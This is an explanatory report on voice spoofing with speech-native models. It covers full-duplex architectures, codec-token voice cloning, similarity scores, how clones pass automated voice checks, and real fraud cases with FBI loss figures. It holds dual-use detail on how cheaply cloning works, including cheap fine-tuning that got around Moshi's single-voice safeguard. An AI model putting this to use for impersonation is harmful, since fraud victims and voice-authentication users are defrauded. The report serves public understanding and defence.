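# Voice spoofing with speech-native language models

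## Speech-native models and the kinds of voice spoofing

Voice spoofing is the use of synthetic speech to make a person or a machine accept a false identity. A caller may sound like the victim's son, or may claim to work for the victim's bank in a voice that isn't copied from any real person. The target may also be an automated telephone line that recognises customers by their voices. Software that reads text aloud in a copied voice is older than the current voice assistants. Speech-native models are language models that take in and produce speech directly, without passing everything through text. They can hold a live conversation, and some can do so in a voice copied from a short recording.

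The same technology is widely used in everyday life. More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as Voice and Dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), which announced a new generation of voice models for ChatGPT. They practise languages, ask for help while their hands are busy, or chat on the way to work.

### From cascaded systems to full-duplex models

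ChatGPT's voice feature has gone through three designs. The original was a cascaded system in which one model transcribed the user's speech, a large language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Because the language model received and produced only text, it could not detect tone, multiple speakers or background noise, or express laughter, singing or emotion, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024).

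A transcript can lose sarcasm, for example. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey of the field, *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, that intonation can tell a listener that a speaker means the opposite of the words. A transcript of the same sentence reads as sincere. They also note that errors compound along the chain. If the transcription model gets a name wrong, the language model replies about the wrong person.

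Running three models one after another also takes time. The chain took 2.8 seconds on average to respond with GPT‑3.5 in the middle, and 5.4 seconds with the larger GPT‑4.

According to *Discourse-Aware Dual-Track Streaming Response for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026), most practical spoken dialogue systems are still cascades, partly because a developer can replace one component without changing the others. In the comparisons that Arora and colleagues reviewed, cascades typically did better on tasks that depend on the meaning of the words and worse on tasks that depend on the speaker or the manner of speaking. Cascades don't have to be as slow as the first ChatGPT voice. *Conversation Coach* (2026) puts the typical delay of current spoken dialogue systems at 700 to 1,000 milliseconds and cites analyses in which well-tuned cascades compete on speed with models that process speech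 directly.

GPT‑4o, which OpenAI announced in May 2024, replaced the chain with a single neural network that accepts and generates audio. It could respond in as little as 232 milliseconds and averaged 320 milliseconds, compared with a gap of about 200 milliseconds between speakers in human conversation. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode used this design. Because the model received audio instead of a transcript, its input could include the user's tone and pacing.

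A model may not use a cue it has access to. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) found speech models that held acoustic information internally but left it largely unused. They therefore performed much like a cascade when the words alone were enough.

Advanced Voice Mode was still turn-based, so the model waited for the user to finish before replying. A small separate program, the turn detector, used silence to detect when the user had finished. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that the system cut the user off if the detector fired too soon, and the reply felt sluggish if it fired too late. A pause for thought or a noise in the room could set it off. Turn-based models also take in nothing new while generating a reply, as Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* explains in presenting the company's own alternative.

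GPT‑Live, which OpenAI released in July 2026, is a full-duplex model, meaning that it can listen and speak at the same time. It processes incoming sound continuously while it generates outgoing sound, and many times a second it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call another program. It can murmur "mhmm" while the user is still talking. According to the *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the release, the model can follow pauses, interruptions and changes of pace without waiting for a clearly defined end of turn.

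GPT‑Live also hands questions that need a web search or long reasoning to a text model (GPT‑5.5 at launch), which runs separately so that the voice model can keep talking until the result comes back. In September 2026 OpenAI opened GPT‑Live to outside developers. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists telephone calls among the model's uses, from restaurant reservations to customer support, and prices the voice layer at $0.05 a minute.

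The full-duplex approach originated outside OpenAI. *Moshi* (2024) describes its model as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. It has no explicit speaker turns and responds in about 200 milliseconds. The Thinking Machines model repeatedly takes in 200 milliseconds of input and generates 200 milliseconds of output.

### How fast the systems respond

Published response times for these systems differ by more than a factor of ten, partly because they measure different things. OpenAI reported that GPT‑4o responds to audio in 320 milliseconds. Agora's *OpenAI Didn't Publish GPT-Live's Latency. So We Measured It* (2026) reports the delay a user would experience. Agora's engineers played recorded speech to the ChatGPT app on an iPhone and timed the gap between the last sound of the question and the first sound of the reply, with 30 trials for each condition. Agora sells real-time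 networking and acknowledges its commercial interest in the subject. The test covered one phone in one place, during launch week.

| System | Design | Time to respond | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT voice with GPT‑3.5 | cascaded | 2.8 s average | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT voice with GPT‑4 | cascaded | 5.4 s average | OpenAI |
| GPT‑4o | turn-based | 0.32 s average | OpenAI |
| ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode, on a phone | cascaded | about 5 s | Agora |
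| ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode, on a phone | turn-based | about 1.3 s median | Agora |
| GPT‑Live‑1, on a phone | full-duplex | about 1.1 s median | Agora |
| Thinking Machines' model, on a benchmark | full-duplex | 0.40 s | Thinking Machines |

Speed also depends on hardware. Arora and colleagues list times of 3,244 and 1,563 milliseconds for the same model, GLM‑4‑Voice, measured by two research groups using different graphics processors.

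In Agora's measurements, the largest gain in speed came from replacing the cascade with a single speech model. Full-duplex operation cut the median delay by only another 205 milliseconds, but it made the delay far more consistent. Nine in ten GPT‑Live replies began no later than about a tenth of a second after the median, while the slowest tenth of Advanced Voice Mode replies took more than 2.3 seconds. When the engineers played background speech while the assistant was talking, the cascade stopped in all 30 trials, Advanced Voice Mode in 20, and GPT‑Live in none. The tradeoff was that GPT‑Live reacted to real interruptions about half a second more slowly than Advanced Voice Mode. Also, the first sound from GPT‑Live may be only "let me check that", with the answer coming later.

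Reasoning delays a speech model's response. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) introduced GPT‑Realtime‑2, a speech model for developers with adjustable reasoning effort. In the Thinking Machines comparison, the model took 1.18 seconds to respond at the lowest setting and 1.63 seconds at the highest. A system can avoid that delay by handing hard questions to a second model.

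For spoofing, the important change is the drop in response delay from about five seconds to about one. Most people on a phone call would find a five-second silence after every remark odd, but they could attribute a one-second silence to a moment's thought or a poor connection.

### Voice cloning and speaker similarity

Voice cloning means producing new speech that sounds like a particular person. The model receives a short recording as an example, called the voice prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) treats cloning as one form of voice generation, which it defines as the ability to create audio with a human-sounding synthetic voice. It lists fraud through impersonation among the possible harms.

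To measure how close a copy comes, researchers use speaker embeddings. A speaker embedding is a list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. A neural network trained to tell speakers apart computes the list from a recording, and two recordings of the same person should produce similar lists even when the words differ. Speaker similarity is the cosine similarity between two such lists, *a* and *b*:

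similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. Treating each list as an arrow in space, the bottom divides by the lengths of both arrows, so that only their directions count. For lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings contain many more numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. A higher value means the voices are more alike, and the maximum is 1.

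Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026) used this measure in *PersonaPlex* to test a full-duplex model they built at the chip maker NVIDIA. They gave the model voice prompts and compared its speech with them. The average similarity was 0.57, and 0.65 for the version NVIDIA released publicly. Four other conversational models, including Moshi and Google's Gemini, scored between 0.00 and 0.10. Those four had fixed voices and could not copy others, so their scores show roughly what the measure gives for unrelated speakers. A score of 0.65 is therefore clear evidence of copying. It does not mean that 65 per cent of listeners would mistake the copy for the original, because the measure compares embeddings and involves no listeners.

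### Three kinds of spoofing

The most familiar form of voice spoofing is imitating a particular person to someone who knows them, such as a parent, a colleague or an employee. This requires cloning, because the listener remembers the real voice and will compare the call with it, at least half-consciously. Cloning may be far from enough, since a relative can ask a question that only the real person could answer. Less is required when the person imitated is a public figure and the audience cannot reply. Arora and colleagues give the example of fake news in a well-known person's voice.

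A caller can also play a role, such as a bank employee, a police officer or a support technician, in a voice that belongs to no real person. The listener has no familiar voice to compare it with, so the call needs no cloning. To be convincing, the caller must know the employer's name and the right details, stay in character, and respond sensibly to unexpected turns in the conversation.

Speech models play assigned roles well for legitimate purposes. Roy and colleagues tested models in 50 customer-service roles, with seven questions for each. In one role, a written description gave the model a name, a job at a health insurer, a list of plans with their prices and the fact that enrolment takes 48 hours. The questions tested whether the model kept to those facts, turned down a request it could not fulfil, and coped with a rude customer. Gemini had the highest average score, 4.73, followed by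 PersonaPlex at 4.48, while Moshi scored 1.75. Gemini used a fixed voice, which shows that a model can play a role well without copying a voice. A rule about whose voice a model may copy would therefore not cover role-playing calls.

Vishing, which is phishing by voice call to obtain money, information or access, can take either of these forms.

An automated voice check, such as one on a telephone banking line, typically computes an embedding from the caller's speech, compares it with one stored for the customer, and accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Spoofing such a check requires cloning, because the synthetic speech has to produce an embedding close to that particular customer's. Conversation matters much less, and hardly at all if the line asks only for a set phrase. Researchers use a similar measure to grade their own clones. The NVIDIA team, for example, took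 its similarity scores from a speaker-verification model, which is built to decide whether two recordings come from one person. A clone that passes the automated check could still sound wrong to the customer's sister, who would notice an unfamiliar turn of phrase. Some automated systems look for signs that speech is synthetic, regardless of whom it resembles, so a caller using an invented voice would have to get past those as well.

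### Sounding like someone and answering back

Older voice cloning was a form of text-to-speech. The user supplied a recording of a voice and a sentence, and the software read the sentence in that voice. This is enough for a voicemail message or a fake news clip, but in a live call, a person or another program had to compose each reply and enter it before the pause became suspicious.

Full-duplex models could already converse, but Roy and colleagues describe the models before theirs as restricted to fixed voices. Their model, PersonaPlex, takes a written role and a voice prompt and converses in that role and voice. On Full-Duplex-Bench, a test of conversational timing that another research group built, the released version responded to interruptions in 0.24 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for Gemini. Human raters scored the naturalness of its dialogue at 2.95 on a five-point scale and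 Gemini's at 2.80, a difference well within the margin of error.

A cascade that ends in a voice-cloning text-to-speech model can also imitate someone and reply to a caller, so this ability is not new to speech-native models. But each step in a cascade adds delay, and the caller's tone is lost at the first step, when speech is converted to text. A speech-native model does the work in one system, which leaves less to assemble and coordinate.

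Building a full-duplex speech model does not take the resources of a large company. *F-Actor* (2026) presents an openly released one that follows instructions about the speaker's voice, the topic and habits such as interrupting. Its developers trained it on 2,000 hours of data within an ordinary academic budget. GPT‑Live, by contrast, speaks only in predefined voices, so ChatGPT users can have a live conversation with it but cannot use it to clone a voice.

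## How a speech model copies a voice from a short recording

A text language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. A speech model does the same with sound that another program has converted into a sequence of numbers. Given a few seconds of someone speaking, it can clone the voice by doing little more than predicting how the recording continues, because most recordings continue in the same voice.

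### From sound to tokens

Digital audio is a list of measurements of a sound wave. Many speech models work with 24,000 measurements a second, each with one of 65,536 possible values. A model that predicted them one by one would need 240,000 predictions for ten seconds of speech.

A neural audio codec compresses a recording into a shorter sequence of numbers called audio codec tokens. Its encoder, a neural network, turns each short slice of sound (a frame) into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the slice. The codec then replaces the vector with the closest entries from fixed tables called codebooks. Each token is the position of an entry in its codebook. Another network, the decoder, turns the entries back into sound.

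A single codebook would need an enormous number of entries to describe every slice of speech well. Codecs therefore use residual quantisation, in which each codebook encodes what the previous one missed. This is like writing a number one digit at a time. Suppose the number is 6.83 and the first codebook contains only whole numbers. The closest entry is 7, which leaves an error of −0.17. A codebook of tenths supplies −0.2, which leaves 0.03, and a codebook of hundredths supplies that. Adding the three entries, 7 − 0.2 + 0.03, gives 6.83.

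In a real codec the entries are vectors, and training sets their values. If *r*(0) is the encoder's vector for a frame, codebook *j* supplies the entry *e*(*j*) that lies closest to the remaining error *r*(*j* − 1), and leaves a new error for the next codebook:

*r*(*j*) = *r*(*j* − 1) − *e*(*j*)

The decoder works from the sum of the chosen entries.

Moshi uses a codec called Mimi. According to *Human-1 by Josh Talks* (2026), which adapts Moshi to Hindi, Mimi has eight codebooks and produces 12.5 frames a second. Training steers the content of the speech into the first codebook and leaves acoustic detail to the other seven. Each codebook has 2,048 entries, as Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026) note in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, their study of watermarks hidden in such tokens. Since 2,048 is 2 to the power of 11, it takes 11 bits to record one token. For ten seconds of a person's voice, the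 count is:

- 12.5 frames a second × 10 seconds = 125 frames
- 125 frames × 8 codebooks = 1,000 tokens
- 1,000 tokens × 11 bits = 11,000 bits, or 1,375 bytes

That is under 1.4 kilobytes, about the size of 230 words of plain text. The uncompressed recording would take 480 kilobytes, nearly 350 times as much. Other codecs use more tokens. For example, the codec in *Voxtral TTS* (2026), a text-to-speech model from the French company Mistral, produces 37 tokens a frame, or 4,625 for the same ten seconds.

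Some speech tokens keep the words but discard almost all information about the speaker's identity. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, tested an older model that uses such tokens. Its speaker similarity was 0.126, close to the level for unrelated voices. Codec tokens preserve far more of the voice, but not all of it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VALL-E 2*, encoded and decoded real recordings with a codec, without using a language model. Similarity to another recording of the same person fell from 0.779 to 0.715.

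### Why predicting the next token copies the voice

Wang and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built VALL‑E, which treats text-to-speech as language modelling over codec tokens. Let *C* be the tokens of the speech to generate, *x* the text to read, and *P* the tokens of the voice prompt. The model learns the probability of the speech given the text and the prompt:

*p*(*C* | *x*, *P*) = *p*(*c*₁ | *x*, *P*) × *p*(*c*₂ | *c*₁, *x*, *P*) × *p*(*c*₃ | *c*₁, *c*₂, *x*, *P*) × …

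Here *c*₁ stands for the tokens of the first frame, *c*₂ for those of the second, and so on. Each frame depends on the text, the prompt and all the speech generated so far. To save time, VALL‑E uses one network to predict only the first codebook's tokens frame by frame. A second network predicts the remaining seven codebooks, handling all the frames of a codebook at once.

Wang and colleagues trained the model on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, cut into pieces of 10 to 20 seconds. For the frame-by-frame network, the tokens up to each point in a piece act as the voice prompt for the rest, which in an audiobook is usually read by the same person. They did not mark any part of a piece as the prompt for this network.

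The training penalty pushes the model to use that regularity. For each token, the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose, in an invented example, that two tokens could continue a vowel, one in the reader's voice and one in a stranger's. A model that ignored the voice would give each a probability of 0.5 and incur a penalty of 1 bit. A model that gave the reader's token 0.9 would incur only 0.15 bits. If all 1,000 tokens in ten seconds were like this one, its total penalty would be about 850 bits lower. A recording is most likely to continue in the same voice, so a model that gets better at continuing recordings also gets better at imitating voices, even though no one set imitation as a goal.

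An experiment by Wang and colleagues showed that VALL‑E takes the words from the text and most of the voice from the voice prompt. When they withheld the prompt from the frame-by-frame network, speaker similarity fell from 0.585 to 0.236, but the word error rate (the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong) stayed at 5.9 per cent.

The same training also makes the model copy other features of a recording. VALL‑E reproduced the echo of the room in the prompt, and it produced angry speech when the prompt was angry. OpenAI reported that GPT‑4o sometimes unintentionally used a voice from its input, as one would expect of a model trained to continue audio.

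The model draws each token at random according to the predicted probabilities, so two runs with the same text and prompt differ in pace and emphasis. The codec's decoder then turns the tokens into sound. Older methods often needed further training for each speaker, but this model copies a new voice without any change to its parameters. A model trained on thousands of speakers has already captured much of how voices differ, so the prompt only has to indicate which kind of voice to continue.

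### VALL‑E and VALL‑E 2

VALL‑E needed a three-second recording of a voice to copy it. Wang and colleagues tested it on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, and on VCTK, in which 108 people with various English accents read sentences. None of the test speakers were in the training data. On LibriSpeech, VALL‑E reached a speaker similarity of 0.580, compared with 0.337 for the best earlier system. Native speakers also rated how closely each clip resembled the target voice, from 1 to 5.

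VALL‑E sometimes slurred, skipped or repeated words. Random sampling made its output unstable, but sampling only from the most likely tokens could trap it in a loop, such as endless silence. Chen and colleagues addressed this in VALL‑E 2, a research project that Microsoft did not release. VALL‑E 2 normally samples from the most likely tokens, but if the chosen token already appears more than once in the last ten, it samples again from the full range. The word error rate on LibriSpeech fell to 1.5 per cent, against 3.1 per cent for a retrained VALL‑E.

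| Model and test | Similarity, clone | Similarity, real speech | Listener rating, clone | Listener rating, real speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALL‑E, LibriSpeech | 0.58 | 0.75 | 4.38 | 4.50 |
| VALL‑E, VCTK, 3 s prompt | 0.38 | 0.55 | 3.81 | 4.29 |
| VALL‑E 2, LibriSpeech | 0.64 | 0.78 | 4.61 | 4.13 |
| VALL‑E 2, VCTK, 3 s prompt | 0.45 | 0.62 | 4.42 | 4.47 |
| VALL‑E 2, VCTK, 10 s prompt | 0.56 | 0.71 | 3.95 | 4.74 |

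The columns for real speech compare two genuine recordings of the same person. On LibriSpeech, listeners rated VALL‑E 2's clones as closer to the target voice than the target's own speech. This is possible because a person's voice varies from one recording to the next, while a clone follows the particular recording in its prompt. Listeners also judged the clones slightly more natural than real speech, by 0.033 on a scale from −3 to 3.

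Chen and colleagues called this "human parity" but said that the conclusion was based only on the two datasets, both of read speech. Even within those datasets, listeners rated clones made from ten-second VCTK prompts well below real recordings, although the automatic similarity score had gone up.

### How Moshi handles two voices at once

Unlike VALL‑E, a conversational model has to produce the words itself, and it has to take in the other person's speech while doing so.

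Moshi processes the user's audio, its own audio and its own text in parallel. Each frame lasts 80 milliseconds (*RetroThinker*, 2026) and contains eight codec tokens for each voice and one text token, 17 in total. A network with seven billion parameters, which began as a text model, combines these tokens with the earlier conversation and predicts the next text token. A smaller network then predicts the accompanying audio tokens.

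Moshi's developers call the text stream an "inner monologue" and found that predicting the text before the sound made the speech much more coherent. During silence, an audio stream contains tokens for silence, so the model does not need to divide the conversation into speaker turns. *Moshi* cites an estimate that overlapping speech makes up 10 to 20 per cent of speaking time in natural conversation.

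Moshi's own audio stream is a continuation, like VALL‑E's output, so the design could in principle produce any voice. Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues wrote in the model card for the public release that they had trained Moshi to produce only one voice, to avoid impersonation.

### PersonaPlex

PersonaPlex, the NVIDIA model that converses in a chosen role and voice, starts from Moshi's parameters and keeps the three streams and the 17 tokens per frame. The network adds the 17 token embeddings into a single vector for each frame, according to *DyaPlex* (Nagano, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which extends the model to body movement.

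Roy and colleagues added a hybrid prompt, which fills the streams before the conversation begins. In the voice segment, a short recording of the target speaker occupies the model's own audio stream while its text stream is empty. In the text segment, a written description of the role occupies the text stream while the audio stream is silent. A steady tone fills the user's stream during both segments. When the conversation starts, the model's past therefore appears to contain speech in the target voice and a description of the role, and the model continues in that voice and role. The two segments work equally well in either order.

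To teach the model to use such prompts, Roy and colleagues needed many conversations in which one speaker's voice and role matched a prompt. They used language models to write the dialogues and voice-cloning text-to-speech models to turn them into speech, with more than 26,000 voice samples from public speech collections. They set aside 2,630 samples for measuring similarity. PersonaPlex learned to clone voices from the resulting synthetic speech, which comprised 1,840 hours of customer-service calls and 410 hours of questions and answers.

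Training took six hours on eight A100 graphics processors. It could be this short because Moshi, whose parameters were already public, supplied the ability to converse. Not all the data was necessary for the voice, either:

| Share of the training data | Speaker similarity | Role-playing score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| none (Moshi) | 0.10 | 1.75 |
| 25% | 0.54 | 4.20 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 4.24 |
| 100% | 0.57 | 4.48 |

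A quarter of the data, about 560 hours, was enough to produce nearly all the gain in voice similarity. Training Moshi to speak in one voice did not prevent another team from later adding voice cloning at low cost.

The version NVIDIA released reached a similarity of 0.65. For privacy, Roy and colleagues replaced the real voices in the generated dialogues with synthetic ones, using a single text-to-speech model, Chatterbox, for all the dialogues. They attribute the higher similarity to Chatterbox, which keeps a voice more consistent. They also added 1,217 hours of real telephone conversations to make the model's reactions and murmurs of agreement more natural.

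### Similarity scores and human listeners

PersonaPlex's scores show that it copies the target voice, but they don't show whether the copy would fool a listener. Roy and colleagues asked human raters how natural the dialogues sounded, but not whether the voice matched the prompt.

Even real recordings of the same person do not score 1 when compared with each other, so a clone should not be expected to. In the VALL‑E and VALL‑E 2 tests, which used the same type of embedding model as PersonaPlex, most comparisons between real recordings of one person averaged between about 0.55 and 0.78. PersonaPlex's score of 0.65 could therefore be close to the level of real speech or well short of it, depending on the recordings. Roy and colleagues give no score for real recordings on their own test, so the size of the gap is unknown.

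Listeners and embedding-based similarity scores can also rank two clones differently. In *MimicLM*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared systems that convert one person's recorded speech into another person's voice and style. Vevo had a higher speaker similarity score than MimicLM (0.652 against 0.601), but listeners rated MimicLM closer to the target (4.62 out of 5 against 4.32). They also found MimicLM much more natural, which may have influenced their similarity ratings.

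Comparing two clips of a stranger is also a different task from that of a parent who compares a phone call, possibly over a bad line, with their memory of their child's voice. The score is closer to what an automated voice check measures, but whether a clone that scores 0.65 would pass depends on the check's threshold and embedding model.

These scores are also averages over many outputs, which vary in quality. When Chen and colleagues generated each VALL‑E 2 sentence five times and kept the best version, average similarity rose from 0.643 to 0.687. A person preparing a voicemail message can likewise choose the best of several attempts, but in a live conversation the listener hears the first one.

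### How much audio a clone needs

Three seconds has been the usual minimum since VALL‑E, and recent work shows what a longer recording adds. Turetzky and Adi (2026), in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, cut prompts from more than 1,500 YouTube recordings and gave them to four openly available text-to-speech models. They compared the output with other speech from the same recording. They counted an output as failed if a speech recogniser got at least half of the words wrong or if the model ran on without stopping. These are the results for three of the models, with prompts chosen at random:

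| Model | Similarity, 3 s | Similarity, 5 s | Similarity, 10 s | Failed outputs, 3 s | Failed outputs, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3‑TTS | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.650 | 3.05% | 1.64% |
| Chatterbox | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.622 | 0.43% | 0.47% |
| F5‑TTS | 0.538 | 0.603 | 0.663 | 3.18% | 1.37% |

Turetzky and Adi used a different embedding model from Roy and colleagues, so the figures can't be compared with PersonaPlex's. Within the table, lengthening the recording from three seconds to ten raises similarity by about 0.1. The choice of passage matters almost as much. For Qwen3‑TTS, the best three-second passages, found by trial, raised similarity by 0.077 over random ones.

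Recordings longer than ten seconds bring less added benefit and can make the result worse. In *Alania-2* (2026), which presents a Turkish text-to-speech model, similarity rose from 0.56 with five seconds of audio to 0.64–0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds. With a minute of audio the model broke down, and the speech recogniser's character error rate reached 47 per cent. Other systems level off sooner. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) found almost no gain beyond four seconds, but a sharp drop below two.

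Human ratings change even less with the length of the recording. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners rated the likeness 3.87 out of 5 with two seconds of reference audio and 4.03 with eight, each with a margin of error of about 0.1. So a voicemail greeting or a short video clip is long enough for many current systems.

Voice clones made from a few seconds of audio have also improved. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) reports similarity scores of 0.700 for English and 0.765 for Chinese on a standard test. Voxtral TTS accepts prompts as short as three seconds, and Mistral has published its weights for non-commercial use. Native speakers preferred Voxtral's cloned speech to that of a commercial ElevenLabs model in 68.4 per cent of blind comparisons.

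### Noise, accent, emotion and long conversations

Most of these tests use better recordings than an impersonator might have. Turetzky and Adi left out videos with telephone-like sound and kept only those in which one English speaker dominates. Their results may not hold for a voice recorded from a phone call or in a crowded room. Noise in the prompt obscures the voice, and the model may continue the noise along with the speech. In the audio-video study, cleaning noisy recordings helped, but cleaning recordings that were already good slightly reduced the likeness.

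Accents that are rare in the training data are harder to copy. Wang and colleagues gave this as a reason for VALL‑E's weaker results on VCTK, since its audiobook training data contains few strong accents and mostly one style of reading. Voice similarity also fell by about 0.05 on average when the audio-video model spoke a different language from the reference recording.

Feng and colleagues had listeners rate accent and emotion separately from the voice itself. MimicLM scored 4.62 for voice, 4.53 for accent and 3.94 for emotion. Vevo did better on emotion, at 4.23, though this was also its lowest likeness score. The automatic emotion score barely distinguished the systems, ranging only from 0.909 to 0.926, so a good score is weak evidence that a clone sounds convincingly frightened or pleased.

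Long conversations are the least tested case. PersonaPlex's training sequences lasted at most 164 seconds, and Moshi's context holds 3,000 frames, or four minutes. A model that continues its own output can also drift from the target voice, because any small departure becomes part of the audio it continues. Alania‑2's developers saw this in text-to-speech. When they generated a longer passage in chunks, each continuing from the last, the voice shifted from chunk to chunk and similarity fell by 0.058 to 0.074, so they went back to conditioning every chunk on the original recording. Roy and colleagues did not measure how similarity changes during a conversation, so their results don't show whether PersonaPlex would still sound like the target ten minutes into a call.

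## Voice fraud cases and what the loss figures measure

Callers posed as relatives, bosses and government officials long before anyone could clone a voice. Cloning can make some of these impersonations more convincing, but it is hard to know how often fraudsters use it. Victims may have no recording of the call, and they can't tell from memory whether a machine produced a familiar voice. Official loss figures help only a little because they count references to AI of any kind.

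### A relative in distress

One morning in May 2026, Deborah Del Mastro of Martinez, California, answered a call from an unknown number. A man told her that a Mexican drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and then played what sounded like the daughter crying for help. Del Mastro followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico from several locations. The caller then told her that her daughter would be at a grocery store. When Del Mastro couldn't find her there, she phoned her daughter and learned that she had been at work the whole time.

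Arshad (2026) reported the case for Fortune in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping*. The headline presents the cloning as fact, but no one has established it. Del Mastro assumed the voice was cloned, and the evidence is that she recognised it. The Martinez police are investigating, and Arshad reports no finding from them about how the callers produced the voice.

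A clone is plausible, since current systems can work from about three seconds of speech and many people have posted that much online. But the voice on the call was crying, and the caller soon cut it off, so Del Mastro had little to compare with her memory. Another person's crying might have been enough to convince a frightened parent.

The fraud also did not require a speech-native model. The man did the talking and the daughter's voice answered no questions, so ordinary text-to-speech software could have produced the clip in advance. A model that converses in a cloned voice would have mattered only if Del Mastro had insisted on speaking to her daughter.

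In the grandparent scam, an older version of this fraud, the caller poses as a grandchild who urgently needs money. WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* covers a prosecution over $21 million in losses. The story mentions that "some perpetrators" clone voices, but this refers to grandparent scams in general, not to the people charged. Readers could easily mistake the $21 million for losses from voice cloning.

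### An executive ordering a payment

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men of defrauding companies around the world. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the losses at $129 million. Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and US extradition requests are pending. The department uses "super intelligence" for what news reports call AI. The announcement does not name the tools.

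The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) summarises the indictment's account. The men told an employee they needed help with a confidential transaction, and used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice or image on calls. The supposed chief executive then referred the employee to lawyers at a large international firm, whom the men also impersonated. The supposed lawyers made the deal seem real, and the employee wired the money to an account the group controlled.

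Prosecutors allege that the men used AI to imitate both the chief executive and the outside lawyers, but the two impersonations probably depended on cloning to different degrees. An employee may know the chief executive's voice from meetings or company videos but is unlikely to know an outside lawyer's, so a confident manner and the right details might have been enough to impersonate the lawyers.

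ABC News lists the losses of six victims, which range from $2.7 million at a Rhode Island bank to $11.6 million at a British financial technology company. They total $31.9 million and average $5.3 million. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the three accused men targeted thousands of companies. If the other victims lost similar amounts, the $129 million would come from only about two dozen successful frauds. The number could be higher, since the indictment may single out the larger losses, but most of the attempts seem to have failed.

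The use of AI in this case is a formal allegation, which is stronger evidence than a victim's impression but is still unproved. The phrase "voice or image" also makes it unclear how many of the calls involved a cloned voice.

The evidence is firmer in an earlier case that Arshad also recounts, because the account comes from the Hong Kong police and not only from the victim. In 2024, a finance worker in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup paid out HK$200 million, or about $25.6 million. The worker had suspected a phishing attempt, but then joined a video call in which the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. Since the worker saw familiar faces as well as hearing familiar voices, the case doesn't show what a voice alone could have achieved.

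### An official with a warning

In August, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) announced charges against three people accused of taking savings and retirement funds from mostly elderly victims. According to the indictment, members of the group warned victims that their identities or accounts were at risk and persuaded them to convert their money into gold or other currency. They then posed as federal agents and collected it in person for "safekeeping". The group allegedly obtained or tried to obtain more than $3 million.

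The victims had never met the agents, so this method needed no cloning.

Frauds of this kind can be extremely costly even without AI. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received about 725 complaints about scams in which a courier collects gold or cash, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Losses totalled $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. About 4,700 other complaints, with losses of $359.7 million, concerned account takeovers, in which criminals may pose as a bank's support staff.

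A speech-native model could take over the caller's part in such a fraud, but the reported cases don't show this happening. In the Arup case and the New York indictment, AI disguises a voice or a face, and in the Del Mastro case a man gave the orders. The FBI does warn that investment fraudsters use AI to generate thousands of conversations, a different one for each recipient, but it doesn't distinguish typed conversations from spoken ones.

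### What the FBI counts as AI-related

IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2 per cent) as AI-related, with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent of the total).

The label means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. It covers fake profiles, chatbot-written emails and celebrity videos as well as cloned voices, and it does not require proof that the criminal used AI. The total can therefore include victims who wrongly suspected a cloned voice, and it leaves out those who were fooled by one without suspecting it.

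These are the crime types most relevant to voice fraud, along with investment fraud, which accounts for most of the money:

| Crime type | All reported losses | AI-related losses | AI-related share of losses | AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632.0 million | 7.3% | 4,356 |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30.3 million | 1.0% | 135 |
| Tech and customer support | $2,135 million | $19.5 million | 0.9% | 574 |
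| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19.0 million | 2.0% | 626 |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7.1 million | 0.9% | 260 |
| Extortion | $122 million | $2.9 million | 2.4% | 1,764 |
| All complaints | $20,877 million | $893.3 million | 4.3% | 22,364 |

The category closest to voice cloning is the "distress" scam, which the FBI describes as using voice cloning to mimic a loved one in trouble. It falls under confidence and romance fraud. Victims reported losing just over $5 million, which is about 0.6 per cent of the AI-related total and about 24 cents of every $1,000 in losses reported to IC3. If every victim had lost as much as Del Mastro, there would have been roughly 930 victims. The FBI doesn't make clear whether the $5 million covers all distress scams or only those in which the victim mentioned AI.

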